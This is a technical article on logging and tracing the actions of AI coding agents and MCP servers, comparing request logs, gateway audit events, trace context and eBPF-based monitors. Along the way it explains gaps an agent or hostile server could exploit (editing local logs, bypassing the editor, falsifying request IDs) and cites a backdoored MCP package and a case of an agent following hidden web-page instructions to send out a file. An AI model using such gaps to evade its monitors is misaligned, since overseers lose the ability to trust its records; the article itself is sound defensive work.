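In an example from the Agent Client Protocol, a successful `fs/write_text_file` call returns `null`, so the log contains the text the agent asked the editor to write but not the text it replaced. An earlier `fs/read_text_file` call may supply the old text, but the agent can ask for just part of a file, and the response includes the editor's unsaved changes. Restoring that text would bring back what the developer had on the screen, which may differ from what was on disk. The saved file can also differ from `content` if the editor formats files on save.

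An ACP log can also be incomplete. An agent may use `fs/write_text_file` only if the editor has declared support for it, and even then it may write directly to disk. In *ACP*, a user's report on the forum for the code editor Cursor, a test client offered to read files for Cursor's agent, but the agent read the file from disk without calling the client. The report covers one product and a read, but an agent could bypass the editor for writes in the same way. Comparing the logged write requests with the files that changed would reveal such writes.

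### What the protocols log

LSP tracing is off unless the client turns it on. The server then sends `$/logTrace` notifications about its own execution, with more detail at the verbose level. Servers can also send individual log messages with `window/logMessage`. The server's developers choose the wording of both, so even a verbose trace need not list the files a command changed.

A log of the LSP messages is more useful for reversing edits. In VS Code, many language extensions have a `trace.server` setting that prints these messages when set to `verbose`. The analyst should turn it on before the server starts, because a log that begins later may lack the `textDocument/didOpen` notifications, which contain the original text.

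LSP has no standard field for trace context. Its request IDs identify a request only within one connection, and a progress token sent with a request can't be used instead because it is valid only until the server replies.

ACP has gone further. Cole, in *Meta Field Propagation Conventions*, proposed reserving keys for trace context in ACP's `_meta` field, and the project marked the proposal as completed in June 2026. The convention covers metadata that the editor passes to the agent, so it doesn't cover write requests, which the agent sends to the editor. An agent could still attach the same keys to its write requests, since all ACP types have a `_meta` field. If it doesn't, the analyst has to match each write to the rest of the session by session ID, path and time.

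## Recording the request and the reply

The agent process, the MCP server, and a gateway can each log the migration request and its reply. A gateway receives requests from clients and forwards them to servers. The invented session has no gateway, but the developer's company could add one.

### The agent process, a gateway and the server

| Logging point | What it can record | Who could alter the log | What bypasses it |
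|---|---|---|---|
| Agent process | Prompt, choice of tool, approval, request and reply, for every backend the agent contacts | The developer, and the agent if its commands can write to the log file | Requests from the agent's shell or the model provider's systems |
| Gateway | Requests and replies of all clients that connect through it, with the account each one used | The gateway's administrators | stdio servers that the agent starts directly, and connections to a server's own address |
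| MCP server | Requests from all its clients, and the work it did for each | The server's author or operator, and for a stdio server also the developer | Access to the same database or service by another route, such as `psql` in the shell |

Only the agent process has the prompt that led to a call, and it also has the text of each request before encryption. But it usually runs under the developer's account, so an unsandboxed shell command can edit a log in the developer's home directory. Sending each entry to another machine within seconds leaves little time to edit it first.

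The agent can't access a gateway's log, but the log covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. The company can force calls to the issue tracker through the gateway by giving the access token to the gateway alone, so that a direct connection fails. For process 4150, the company would have to move the database server behind the gateway or start the server through a wrapper that copies its messages.

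The server can log the SQL it sent next to the request it received, so its log is the most informative of the three if it records both accurately. If the server falsifies entries, its log is the least trustworthy.

An analyst with two of these logs can check one against the other. If the gateway logged a call that the agent process didn't, the call came from another client or from the shell, or somebody deleted the agent's entry.

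### Teleport's audit events

Teleport's *MCP Servers Audit Events* lists the records that its commercial access gateway writes. In one example, the gateway refuses a call to a tool named `write_file`. Teleport doesn't define every field, so some of the uses below are inferred from the field names.

| Field | Value in the example | Use to an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| `event`, `code` | `mcp.session.request`, `TMCP003E` | Kind of event; codes ending in `E` are failures |
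| `time` | 23 May 2025, to the millisecond | Ordering events and matching them to other logs |
| `user` | `ai-user` | The account that made the call |
| `app_name` | `mcp-everything` | The MCP server as the gateway knows it |
| `server_id`, `namespace` | A long identifier, `default` | Probably the part of Teleport that handled the call |
| `sid` | A long identifier | Grouping the events of one session |
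| `uid`, `ei` | A long identifier, 0 | Identifying and ordering the audit events themselves |
| `success`, `error` | `false`, `access denied` | Whether the gateway reported a failure, and which |
| `message` | Request ID 2, `tools/call`, tool name, path `/etc/passwd` | What the client asked for |

None of the listed events contains the server's reply to a tool call. If the migration had gone through this gateway, the log would show who requested it and with which file, but not the server's reply, "Applied 1 migration." The `success` field is not a reliable substitute for the reply. Teleport's example of a failed session end has `success: true` alongside an HTTP 405 error, so a search for failures should also check `code` and `error`.

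The `message` field includes the tool's full arguments. That helps with reconstruction, but a log of `write_file` calls could also hold the text of every file the agent wrote, including any passwords.

### What changed on 28 July 2026

Teleport's examples still include sessions and an opening `initialize` message, but the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed both. According to Model Context Protocol, each request now travels on its own. The revision affects several keys that analysts use to join logs.

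| Information | Before the revision | Since the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Session | The server could issue an `Mcp-Session-Id`, which later requests had to carry | No protocol-level session |
| Client name and version | In the opening handshake | In each request, though a client may leave it out |
| Server name and version | In the opening handshake | In each result, though a server may leave it out |
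| Method and tool name | In the JSON body | Also in the HTTP headers `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` |
| State that spans several calls | Could depend on the session | An explicit identifier in the request |
| Trace context | A convention outside the specification | Documented keys in the request's metadata |

The main loss is the session ID, which let an analyst find all of one client's calls to a server with a single search. JSON-RPC request IDs can't replace it, because the Model Context Protocol only requires an ID to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. A client may therefore reuse an ID once it has received the reply. Grouping calls by server process doesn't work either, because a client may send requests from unrelated conversations to the same stdio process.

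One call can also produce several requests. If the database server requires the developer to confirm the migration, it returns a result of type `input_required`, and the client resends the call with the answer. In the Model Context Protocol's example, the resent call has a new ID. A broken response stream also leads to a new ID, which affects undoing, as discussed later. Counting requests therefore overstates the number of migrations the agent initiated.

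In return, each log entry is easier to read by itself. The client's name and version now come with the request, but the sender supplies them and nobody verifies them, so a script can identify itself as Claude Code. Under the Model Context Protocol, these names are meant for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. Teleport's `user` field is better evidence of who made a call if the gateway checked a login.

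The new headers let an ordinary web proxy log tool names without parsing JSON. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it, so it shouldn't execute a call with a false tool name in the header. The arguments appear only in the body unless the server's author marks some of them to be copied into headers. In Model Context Protocol's example, a call to `execute_sql` has its region in the header `Mcp-Param-Region` and its SQL query only in the body. The headers don't help with logging process 4150, because it uses stdio, and stdio messages have no HTTP headers.

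Servers that keep state between calls now give the client a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back as a tool argument. The handle then appears in the request log and can connect related calls, unless someone redacts it.

The revision also deprecated MCP's Logging feature, through which a server sent log messages to its client. Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026) tells developers to write to standard error for stdio servers or to use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs, measurements and traces from programs. The feature stays available until at least the first revision on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). But the new rules forbid a server to send log messages for a request that doesn't specify a log level, so a log that depends on these messages can stop receiving them without warning when the client is upgraded.

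Each server's author chose what to report, so logging was never an audit trail. When servers move their logging to standard error, an MCP client may discard the output, so the analyst should check that the agent process saves it.

### Following one call with trace context

SEP-414, a finished proposal on MCP's official site, documents how a request can carry trace context. It reserves the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the `_meta` field. Most other standard keys there have the prefix `io.modelcontextprotocol/`, but these three keep their plain names because existing programs already used them. Differing spellings would break traces, according to MCP.

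With these keys, the complete migration request could be as follows. On the stdio transport, the client would send it as one line.

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call",
 "params":{
  "name":"apply_migration",
  "arguments":{"file":"0042_add_archived_at.sql"},
  "_meta":{
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion":"2026-07-28",
   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
     {"name":"example-agent","version":"3.1.0"},
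   "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities":{},
   "traceparent":
     "00-7c1e09a4d25b4f6e8a3390bb51d7e2f4-3f9a61c07be2d854-01",
   "baggage":"gen_ai.conversation.id=s-81f2"}}}
```

The value of `traceparent` has four parts: the format's version (`00`), a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, a span ID of 16, and flags (`01`). A span is a timed record of one operation. It has its own ID and usually the ID of the span that caused it. The identifiers travel like this:

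1. When the developer submits the prompt, the agent process chooses a random trace ID. It opens a span for the tool call, with the ID `3f9a61c07be2d854`.
2. The client writes both IDs into `traceparent` and sends the request.
3. The MCP server reads `traceparent` and opens its own span, `c84d02e97a15b36f`. It keeps the trace ID and records the agent's span as the parent.
4. Before calling another program, the server writes a new `traceparent` with the same trace ID and its own span ID.
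5. Each program exports its spans to a collector, where the analyst can find them all by searching for the trace ID.

If the downstream call uses HTTP, the server puts the new value in a `traceparent` header. PostgreSQL's protocol has no such header, but the server can add the value to the SQL as a comment:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN archived_at timestamptz
/*traceparent='00-7c1e09a4d25b4f6e8a3390bb51d7e2f4-c84d02e97a15b36f-01'*/;
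```

If PostgreSQL logs its statements, the comment appears in the log. Someone who starts from the altered table can then follow the comment to span `c84d…`, then to its parent `3f9a…`, and then to the agent's tool call.

The `baggage` field can partly replace the lost session ID. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation of a Go library, describes reading a conversation ID from `baggage` and attaching it to MCP spans. The same conversation ID can reach several servers, which `Mcp-Session-Id` was not designed to do. It also reaches outside vendors, who could use it to link calls, so a company may want to remove it from requests that leave its network.

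### Where the chain breaks

A server can conform to MCP and ignore the trace keys. The official Ruby library makes them available to the code behind each tool, as Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* explains. But the change described in GitHub's *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414* deliberately left out OpenTelemetry, following the TypeScript library. Unless the server's author adds code that opens a span, the trace ends at the agent. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the Python library's 1.x line needs changes to its private internals before a server can join the client's trace, while the 2.x line passes the context on by itself.

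Connection pools can attach a change to the wrong request. A database server often keeps a few connections open and reuses them. If it stores the trace ID as a setting when it opens a connection, every later statement on that connection carries the ID of the first call. Adding the ID to each statement avoids this. Queues cause a similar problem when a server accepts a call, answers it, and does the work later without saving the trace context.

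Many tracing systems also sample, which means they keep only a fraction of traces to save money. If the agent process, the MCP server and a third service each keep one trace in ten and choose independently, all three records survive for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one call in a thousand. Programs that follow the sampling flag at the end of `traceparent` make the same choice, so one call in ten has a complete trace and the other nine have none. That is good enough for finding slow requests but not for accounting for a migration. The request record should therefore be a separate log that covers every call and includes the trace ID whether or not the tracing system keeps the trace. (MCP has its own, unrelated Sampling feature, in which a server asks the client's model for text. The July revision deprecated it.)

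MCP does not authenticate these identifiers. A faulty or hostile program can put any trace ID on its spans, so a shared ID is a strong lead if you trust the system's programs but weak evidence otherwise.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions and the agents' own exports

OpenTelemetry also publishes conventions for naming the data in MCP spans, so that one search works across products. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* now only redirects to a separate repository. The attribute list left behind, OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, still includes `mcp.session.id` and the `initialize` method, which both come from the protocol as it was before July 2026. A feature request on GitHub gives the status of the MCP conventions as "Development" and describes separate client and server spans. Names may still change, so anyone who keeps these records for years should note which version of the conventions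 they follow.

Claude Code can export its activity through OpenTelemetry, but Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains that telemetry is off until the user sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and chooses an exporter. Even then, the export omits most MCP server names, tool names and arguments unless the user also sets `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. To include what tools return, the user needs to set `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` and turn on tracing, a beta feature with its own switch. Claude Code truncates this content at 60 KB by default.

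An administrator can lock the collector's address in managed settings so that developers can't redirect the data, but a developer can still turn an exporter off unless the administrator sets that option too. A gap in the event numbers may mean that an event was lost. Panther, whose security product reads these events, says the counter runs within a session, but Anthropic numbers events per Claude Code process, so the numbering can restart when a session is resumed.

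With tracing on, Claude Code adds a `traceparent` header to requests it sends to HTTP MCP servers. By default it omits the header when `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` points to a proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognise. Shell commands receive the trace context in an environment variable. Anthropic describes no equivalent for stdio servers, and Claude Code doesn't pass them its OpenTelemetry settings. If the agent in the invented session were Claude Code, an analyst should assume the trace stops before process 4150 unless a test shows otherwise. A server that reads the trace context keys only from `_meta` could also miss a value sent in an HTTP header.

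Codex also has an optional OpenTelemetry export, configured in the `[otel]` table of `config.toml`. Its events include approval decisions and tool results. Option names and defaults change between releases, so the surest way to check what either product exports is to make a harmless MCP call and look at what reaches the collector.

### What a complete request log still missed

In September 2025, a package named `postmark-mcp` appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. It let agents send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that an impostor built trust over 15 versions before adding a back door in version 1.0.16. The security company Koi, which reported the back door, found that it was a single line of code, line 231, which added a hidden (BCC) recipient to every message. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry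 in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

Suppose an agent used this server to send an invoice to one customer. The agent's log and a gateway's log would both contain a request with one recipient and a reply reporting success. Trace context wouldn't expose the hidden copy either, because the server added the extra recipient in its own request to Postmark, after receiving the agent's. The server's log couldn't be relied on, because the attacker wrote the server. Koi advises users to search their email logs for the hidden address, which works because the mail system keeps its own effect record.

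The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed 20% were in active use, and guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day to the attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 total downloads and an upload date of 15 September. The OSV entry appeared on 26 September, so the weekly figure is based on a short period, and neither number measures how many people sent mail with the bad version.

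An organisation that had logged the server's version with each call could have separated the affected emails from the earlier ones. The version a server reports about itself isn't reliable enough for this, so the log should include the version from the package manager or a hash of the installed code. Keeping a copy of the code is also sensible, because the developer deleted `postmark-mcp` from npm after Koi made contact.

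### How far the new revision answers its critics

In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP on 30 September 2026, Duraphe asks whether an organisation can find out what an agent did and who authorised it. Duraphe welcomes MCP's new support for managing agents' access through a company's identity provider, but argues that the protocol still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, which leaves gaps in accountability and compliance.

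The criticism is stronger on logging than on tracing. SEP-414 gives programs a common place to put trace identifiers, and the new headers give gateways a standard way to record tool names. But MCP doesn't require anyone to send trace context, keep a log or record who approved a call. According to MCP's Python documentation, nothing in the protocol replaces the deprecated Logging feature. Central access control narrows down which agents could have altered `orders`, but it doesn't identify the one that did, and a shared credential hides the person as well.

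### A minimal record for the migration call

A company that wants to account for the migration has to define its own record. The agent process could write this entry just before it sends the request, with hashes shortened here for reading:

```json
{"event":"request","time":"2026-09-14T14:02:11.084Z",
 "logged_by":"agent","session":"s-81f2","user":"dana",
 "approval":"dana, 14:02:09",
 "server":"orders_db","server_code_sha256":"b20c…",
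 "server_process":"4150, started 13:40:16",
 "request_id":7,
 "trace_id":"7c1e09a4d25b4f6e8a3390bb51d7e2f4",
 "span_id":"3f9a61c07be2d854",
 "tool":"apply_migration","tool_definition_sha256":"e77a…",
 "arguments":{"file":"0042_add_archived_at.sql"},
 "file_sha256":"41d9…"}
```

And this one when the reply arrives:

```json
{"event":"reply","time":"2026-09-14T14:02:11.960Z",
 "logged_by":"agent","session":"s-81f2","request_id":7,
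 "span_id":"3f9a61c07be2d854",
 "result_type":"complete","is_error":false,
 "text":"Applied 1 migration."}
```

Logging the request and the reply as separate entries is safer than logging only finished calls. If process 4150 crashes before it replies, a log of finished calls has no trace of the request. With separate entries, the analyst can see that the request has no matching reply and knows to check the database.

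| Field | Why somebody will need it |
|---|---|
| Times of request and reply | They limit the search in PostgreSQL's log to about a second |
| Logging point | It shows who could have altered the entry |
| Session, user and approval | They connect the change to a conversation and a responsible person |
| Server, code hash and process | They identify the program that ran, and the process to look up in a system trace |
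| Request ID | It pairs the reply with the request, together with the session and span ID |
| Trace and span IDs | They lead to the server's own records and the SQL comment |
| Tool name and definition hash | They show which description of the tool the model was given |
| Arguments and file hash | They show what to undo, and whether the script has changed since |
| Result type, error flag and text | They preserve the server's claim, for comparison with the database |

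The record includes a hash of the file because the file's contents can change while its name stays the same. If someone edited `0042_add_archived_at.sql` the next day, an analyst who read the new version would plan the wrong reversal. The server reads the file slightly after the agent process hashes it, so a hash from the server would be better evidence, if the server's author provides one.

The record keeps the migration's argument in plain text because an undo needs the file name. Passwords and access tokens should never enter the log. For personal data, a hash can show that two calls used the same value without storing it, but an ordinary hash of a short value is easy to reverse. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possibilities, so a computer that tries a billion a second can test them all in ten seconds. A keyed hash such as HMAC, which mixes in a secret key, prevents this as long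 as the key stays out of the log. Before hashing a whole set of arguments, a program must put the JSON fields in a fixed order, or two requests with the same arguments can produce different hashes.

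## Recording what a local server does to the machine

The request record for the migration shows that process 4150 received a file name and replied with one sentence. An analyst can use eBPF to log what the process did on the laptop in between, because eBPF records events in the kernel and requires no changes to the server. It is harder to work out which request caused each logged event.

### What an eBPF probe captures

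A probe is an eBPF program attached to a point in the kernel's code. Three kinds of event matter most for a local server.

| Effect | Where a probe can attach | What the event contains |
|---|---|---|
| File opened | The `openat` system call | Process and thread numbers, path, flags, result |
| Process started | The kernel's `sched_process_fork` and `sched_process_exec` events | Numbers of parent and child, program started |
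| TCP connection | The kernel function `tcp_v4_connect` | Process number, addresses, ports, time in nanoseconds |

The connection fields come from *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026). The probe fires once per connection, however many messages the program sends over it. If process 4150 opened its connection to PostgreSQL at 13:40 and kept it open, the migration at 14:02 produces no connection event. The probed function handles only IPv4, so a connection to `localhost` over IPv6 needs a second probe.

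When process 4150 opens the migration script, the event might look like this:

```json
{"time_ns":21081102340118,"event":"openat",
 "pid":4150,"tid":4150,"comm":"example-postgre",
 "path":"/shop/migrations/0042_add_archived_at.sql",
 "flags":"O_RDONLY","result":11}
```

The timestamp counts from the machine's start, so a tool has to convert it before anyone can compare it with the agent's log. The request ID, 7, is missing because it was in the JSON text that process 4150 read from a pipe, which the kernel handles only as bytes. When the server later calls `openat`, it passes a path and some flags but nothing that identifies the request.

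A probe at the start of a system call logs attempts, including those that fail. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, argue that a record of what happened also needs the outcome. For most types of probe, this means attaching a second one where the call returns, which roughly doubles the work per event. Probes on the Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks, where the kernel checks permissions, can avoid the second probe by running after all the other checks have passed.

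It is also harder for a program to falsify what an LSM hook records. A program usually gives the kernel a path as a pointer into its own memory, and a hostile program can change the text there after a probe at the start of the system call has read it but before the kernel does. In Linux 6.14, 282 of the 407 system calls take at least one such pointer, according to Houssel and colleagues. An LSM hook runs after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments.

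Opening a file for writing doesn't prove that the program wrote to it, so an effect record also needs probes on writes, deletions and renames. Even these probes miss some changes. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that counts a write only if the kernel reports transferring at least one byte. It misses changes to memory-mapped files, which a program edits by writing to its own memory. It also misses operations made through `io_uring`, an interface that lets a program queue file operations without a separate system call for each.

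### Capturing the MCP messages as well

MCPSpy, an open-source monitor, uses eBPF to record the messages between an MCP client and server. It attaches to `vfs_read` and `vfs_write`, the kernel functions for ordinary reads and writes, and keeps data that looks like JSON. To identify the sender and receiver, MCPSpy stores a hash of what one process writes and looks for another process that reads the same bytes, according to Linux Code Review Hub's *Non‑Intrusive MCP Observability with eBPF*. For the migration, MCPSpy would record a `tools/call` entry with process 4100 as the sender and process 4150 as the receiver.

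MCPSpy records requests to the server but not what the server does next. Its advantage over the logs in the previous section is that neither the agent nor the server writes the record. Ecosyste.ms' *MCPSpy* (2025), a copy of the project's README from July 2025, states that this version covered only the stdio transport and missed messages larger than 16 KB. A request to write a 20 KB file would therefore have left no entry.

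If a server handles one request at a time, these entries are enough to connect effects to requests. The analyst attributes to request 7 everything that process 4150 and its descendants did from when 4150 read the request until it wrote the reply. For the migration, this interval is just under 0.9 seconds. This method misses any work the server does after replying, and if two requests overlap, timing alone can't show which one caused an effect during the overlap.

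### AgentSight: ancestry, timing and arguments

AgentSight starts from the language model's response instead of the MCP message. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, attach probes to `SSL_read` and `SSL_write`, the functions with which many programs receive and send encrypted data. The probes copy the text while it is unencrypted, which gives AgentSight the model's prompts and responses. Other probes log process starts, file opens and connections. The program then links a response to later events using three clues:

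- **Process lineage:** the event comes from the agent process or one of its descendants.
- **Temporal proximity:** the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Argument matching:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

In the invented session, process 4150 descends from the agent, so its events pass the lineage filter. The name `0042_add_archived_at.sql` is in both the model's response and the `openat` call. But the developer approved the call at 14:02:09 and the agent sent it two seconds later, so even the longest time window had closed before the server received the request. Any approval prompt can make the timing check fail this way. Zheng and colleagues don't explain how the program decides when the clues conflict.

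The clues also link an event to a model response, which can contain several tool calls. If one response requests two calls to the same server, lineage and timing can't show which call caused an event. Argument matching can, but only for values that the model wrote. If the migration script opens a second file that the model never mentioned, argument matching can't link that event to a call.

AgentSight then sends the linked events to a second language model, which writes an assessment of what the agent was doing. In one test, an agent building a C project followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. These assessments are useful for noticing suspicious behaviour, but they aren't evidence that a particular request caused a particular write. None of the paper's three case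 studies involves an MCP server.

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without the tool. With AgentSight, Claude Code took 3.4% longer to analyse a repository, 4.9% longer to write code and 0.4% longer to compile a project.

### Anand's map from process to request

Anand, in *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level*, proposes to put the request ID into the kernel's events directly. Anand, a software engineer at IBM, presented the design at MCP Dev Summit Bengaluru (2026) on 10 June. It uses an eBPF map, a table that both eBPF programs and ordinary programs can read and write. For the migration it would work like this:

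1. Process 4150 receives request 7 and writes the entry `4150 → 7` into the map.
2. If 4150 starts a child, a probe on process creation copies the entry, so the child also maps to 7. The child's own children inherit it in the same way.
3. When any process opens a file, starts a program or makes a connection, a probe looks up its process number. If the map has an entry, the probe logs the event with the request ID.
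4. If the map has no entry, the probe stops there and logs nothing.

Unlike AgentSight, this design needs no time window. A child process keeps its request ID even if it runs for ten minutes after the reply. It also covers programs that the server's own log would omit, such as a `curl` command started by a script.

The server has to write the map entry, so somebody has to change the server or its library and give it permission to write to the map, despite the slides' claim of "Zero changes to your MCP server". The slides' narrower claim that each tool's code can stay as it is is more plausible, because a shared library that receives every request could write the entry before passing the request on.

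This also weakens the claim in the talk's abstract that no fault in the application can suppress the audit trail. A hostile server can't stop the kernel from running the probes, but it can write the wrong ID into the map, or write no ID, so that the probe logs nothing. The operator could avoid this with a wrapper, a small program between the agent and the server that writes the entry before forwarding each request. An eBPF program that reads the ID from the message, as MCPSpy reads messages, might also work.

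Clients may reuse JSON-RPC IDs, so the map should hold the span ID or another value that never repeats. The slides list probes for opening files, starting programs and connecting, but none for deleting or renaming files. Anand reports an overhead of less than 1% of CPU time but doesn't describe the workload or the measurement.

### Two requests in one server

Suppose the agent sends process 4150 two requests at almost the same time. Request 41 asks it to back up the table `orders` to a file, and request 42 asks only for a list of tables. The server follows Anand's design and deletes its map entry when it replies.

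| Time | What happens | Entry for 4150 | Event charged to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:31:05.000 | 4150 receives request 41 | 41 | |
| 14:31:05.020 | 4150 receives request 42 and overwrites the entry | 42 | |
| 14:31:05.050 | For request 41, 4150 starts `pg_dump` as process 4302, which inherits the entry | 42 | 42 (wrong) |
| 14:31:05.060 | Process 4302 creates `/shop/orders.dump` | 42 | 42 (wrong) |
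| 14:31:05.080 | 4150 answers request 42 and deletes its entry | None | |
| 14:31:05.300 | For request 41, 4150 writes a checksum file | None | Not logged |

This record wrongly attributes the database dump to a request to list tables, and shows no effect from the backup request. The kernel reported every event correctly, but the map held only one request per process. Anand notes in the slides that a server may handle many requests at once, and rejects watching a process number for that reason. But a map entry keyed by the same process number doesn't distinguish between those requests either.

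One remedy is to keep an entry for each thread. A thread is a separate line of execution within a process, and the kernel gives each one its own number. An eBPF program can get the process and thread numbers from a single call, but MCPSpy's published code keeps only the process number. If the server assigns request 41 to thread 4153 and request 42 to thread 4154, separate entries distinguish the two requests, provided the probe on process creation gives each child process a copy of the entry for the thread that started it.

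MCP servers written in JavaScript, and many in Python, instead use one thread that switches between requests whenever one has to wait. Such a server would have to rewrite the entry at every switch. Node.js, which runs most JavaScript servers, also passes many file operations to a pool of worker threads, and those threads would have no entry unless the server supplied one.

An outside probe can't easily record for the server when work on a request begins, because there is no standard function at which to do so. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of authorisation in MCP servers, found that servers differ widely in how they get from a `tools/call` message to the code that carries it out.

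The version of Agent-Warden that uses "task-local storage" wouldn't separate the two requests either. Although this Linux feature attaches data to a single thread, Cui and colleagues deliberately make all threads of a process share the main thread's marker.

Another remedy is to start a new server process for each call. The process ID then identifies the request, and the wrapper that starts the process can write the map entry. The wrapper can also put each process in its own cgroup, a group of processes that the kernel manages together. Child processes stay in the group even if their parent exits, unless a program with permission moves them.

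Cgroups also reduce the CPU time that filtering takes. Houssel and colleagues attached an LSM probe to one container's cgroup and ran a test that started many processes, while a second container that they didn't need to monitor did the same work. The probe raised CPU time by 0.45%. It raised CPU time by 0.85% when it ran for every process and checked the cgroup in its own code, and by 1.66% when it logged everything for later filtering.

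| Remedy | Separates 41 from 42? | What it requires | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry per thread | If each request keeps its own thread | Server code that sets the entries | Servers that switch between requests on one thread |
| Process per call | Yes | A wrapper, and time to start each process | Data the server keeps in memory between calls |
| Server per session | No | An agent that starts separate servers | Overlapping calls within one session |
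| One request at a time | Yes | A wrapper that holds back the next request | Slower calls, and work that continues after a reply |

Running a separate server for each session stops one developer's calls from mixing with another's, but it doesn't help when one agent sends both requests. For a server that can change things, the simplest fix is usually to hold back request 42 until the server has answered 41. The wrapper must still forward cancellations immediately. Read-only calls can go to a second copy of the server so they don't have to wait.

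### Labels that stay with files

An agent can also cause changes long after it has exited, for instance by writing a script that the system's scheduler runs that night. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, so a process tree or a map of process numbers won't link the script's changes to the agent.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling files as well as processes. Like AgentSight, AgentLoupe reads the agent's prompts before encryption. It numbers each new, independent prompt and labels the thread that sent it. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes to a file, AgentLoupe stores the label with the file's inode, the kernel's record of the file, which stays the same if someone renames the file. Any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. Network sockets pass labels on in a similar way. Each logged event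 includes its label, so AgentLoupe doesn't use a time window.

If every process that opens a labelled file passes the label on, much of the machine may soon carry it. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. It also blocks transfers that would replace a newer label with an older one or bring in a label from another session, but logs them so an analyst can still follow the connection.

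To cover the migration, the label would have to pass from the agent (process 4100) to the server (process 4150). The server started before the developer typed the first prompt, so it inherited no label for that prompt, and the request reaches it through a pipe. The paper gives rules for new processes, files, programs and sockets, but none for pipes. The file rule doesn't help, because it passes a label on when a process opens a file, and the server inherited the pipe already open. Unless the software does more than the paper describes, the label stops at the agent process.

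AgentLoupe's labels are also coarser than tool calls. In one of the paper's case studies, a single label covered five exchanges with the model. Even if the labels did reach the server, requests 41 and 42 would probably share one.

Bao and colleagues measured the monitoring overhead on three tasks with Claude Code, five runs each, and tested AgentSight on the same machine. The table shows how much longer each task took than with no monitor running.

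| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, labels not passed on | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Most of AgentLoupe's overhead comes from propagating labels. The figures are rough, because a model's response time varies between runs and the paper gives only averages. A result of −0.1% would mean that monitoring made the computer faster, so differences of a percentage point or two may be chance.

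The paper's two case studies test AgentLoupe on the delayed effects it was built for. In one, the system's scheduler later ran something that an agent had installed. In the other, a new session followed instructions that an earlier session had left in a file. AgentLoupe traced each effect back to the session that wrote the file. Both trails pass through files rather than a running tool server. The case studies show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones.

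Agent-Warden follows files in much the same way, and Cui and colleagues tested it more systematically. They planted a known chain in which an agent's script wrote and renamed a file, and an independent program then read it. Both versions of Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain in all 30 runs on each of two machines.

Agent-Warden's marker is a single bit, however, so it shows that an event is connected to the agent but not which request the event belongs to. Process 4150 would be marked from its start, and so would everything it did, whichever request it was handling. When a marked child exits, Agent-Warden also marks its parent. Cui and colleagues note that if the original parent has already exited, the mark may go to a system process such as `systemd`. Since children inherit the marker, every service that `systemd` started afterwards would then appear connected to the agent.

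Agent-Warden's file labels can also disappear, because they are attached to inodes only in memory. They are lost when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards the inode's record to free memory. A script labeled before a reboot would have no label if it ran afterward.

### Effects in PostgreSQL and on other machines

PostgreSQL isn't a descendant process of the agent, so AgentSight's lineage filter discards its events and Anand's map has no entry for it. Adding PostgreSQL to a filter by hand would capture its work for every client, without request IDs.

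AgentLoupe might carry a label to PostgreSQL over the local network socket, though the paper doesn't test this. Even if it does, the label might not reach the table's files, because PostgreSQL changes tables in shared memory and a background process often writes the changed blocks to disk later. Cui and colleagues say Agent-Warden doesn't yet follow shared memory, and AgentLoupe's published rules don't mention it.

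For the issue tracker, probes on the laptop can show only the connection to the vendor and how much data the agent sent.

### Comparing files before and after a call

It's also possible to find changed files without tracing anything. The analyst, or a wrapper around the server, lists the files before a call, lists them again after the reply and compares the two:

```sh
find /shop -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k2 > before.txt
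# the tool call runs here
find /shop -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k2 > after.txt
diff before.txt after.txt
```

This method finds new, deleted and altered files however they were changed and whichever process changed them, including changes made through memory-mapped files or `io_uring` and those in build directories that `git status` ignores. It doesn't need root privileges for files the developer can read, and it works on macOS, where lightweight tracing is difficult. Dumbris (2026) explains in *How MCPProxy Could Monitor MCP Server File Access Without Docker* that Apple allows only recognised security vendors to use its monitoring framework. On Linux, Dumbris plans to log file opens, deletions, connections and process starts with seccomp, a kernel feature that can pause a system call while another program inspects it. The log would record activity by server process, without request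 IDs.

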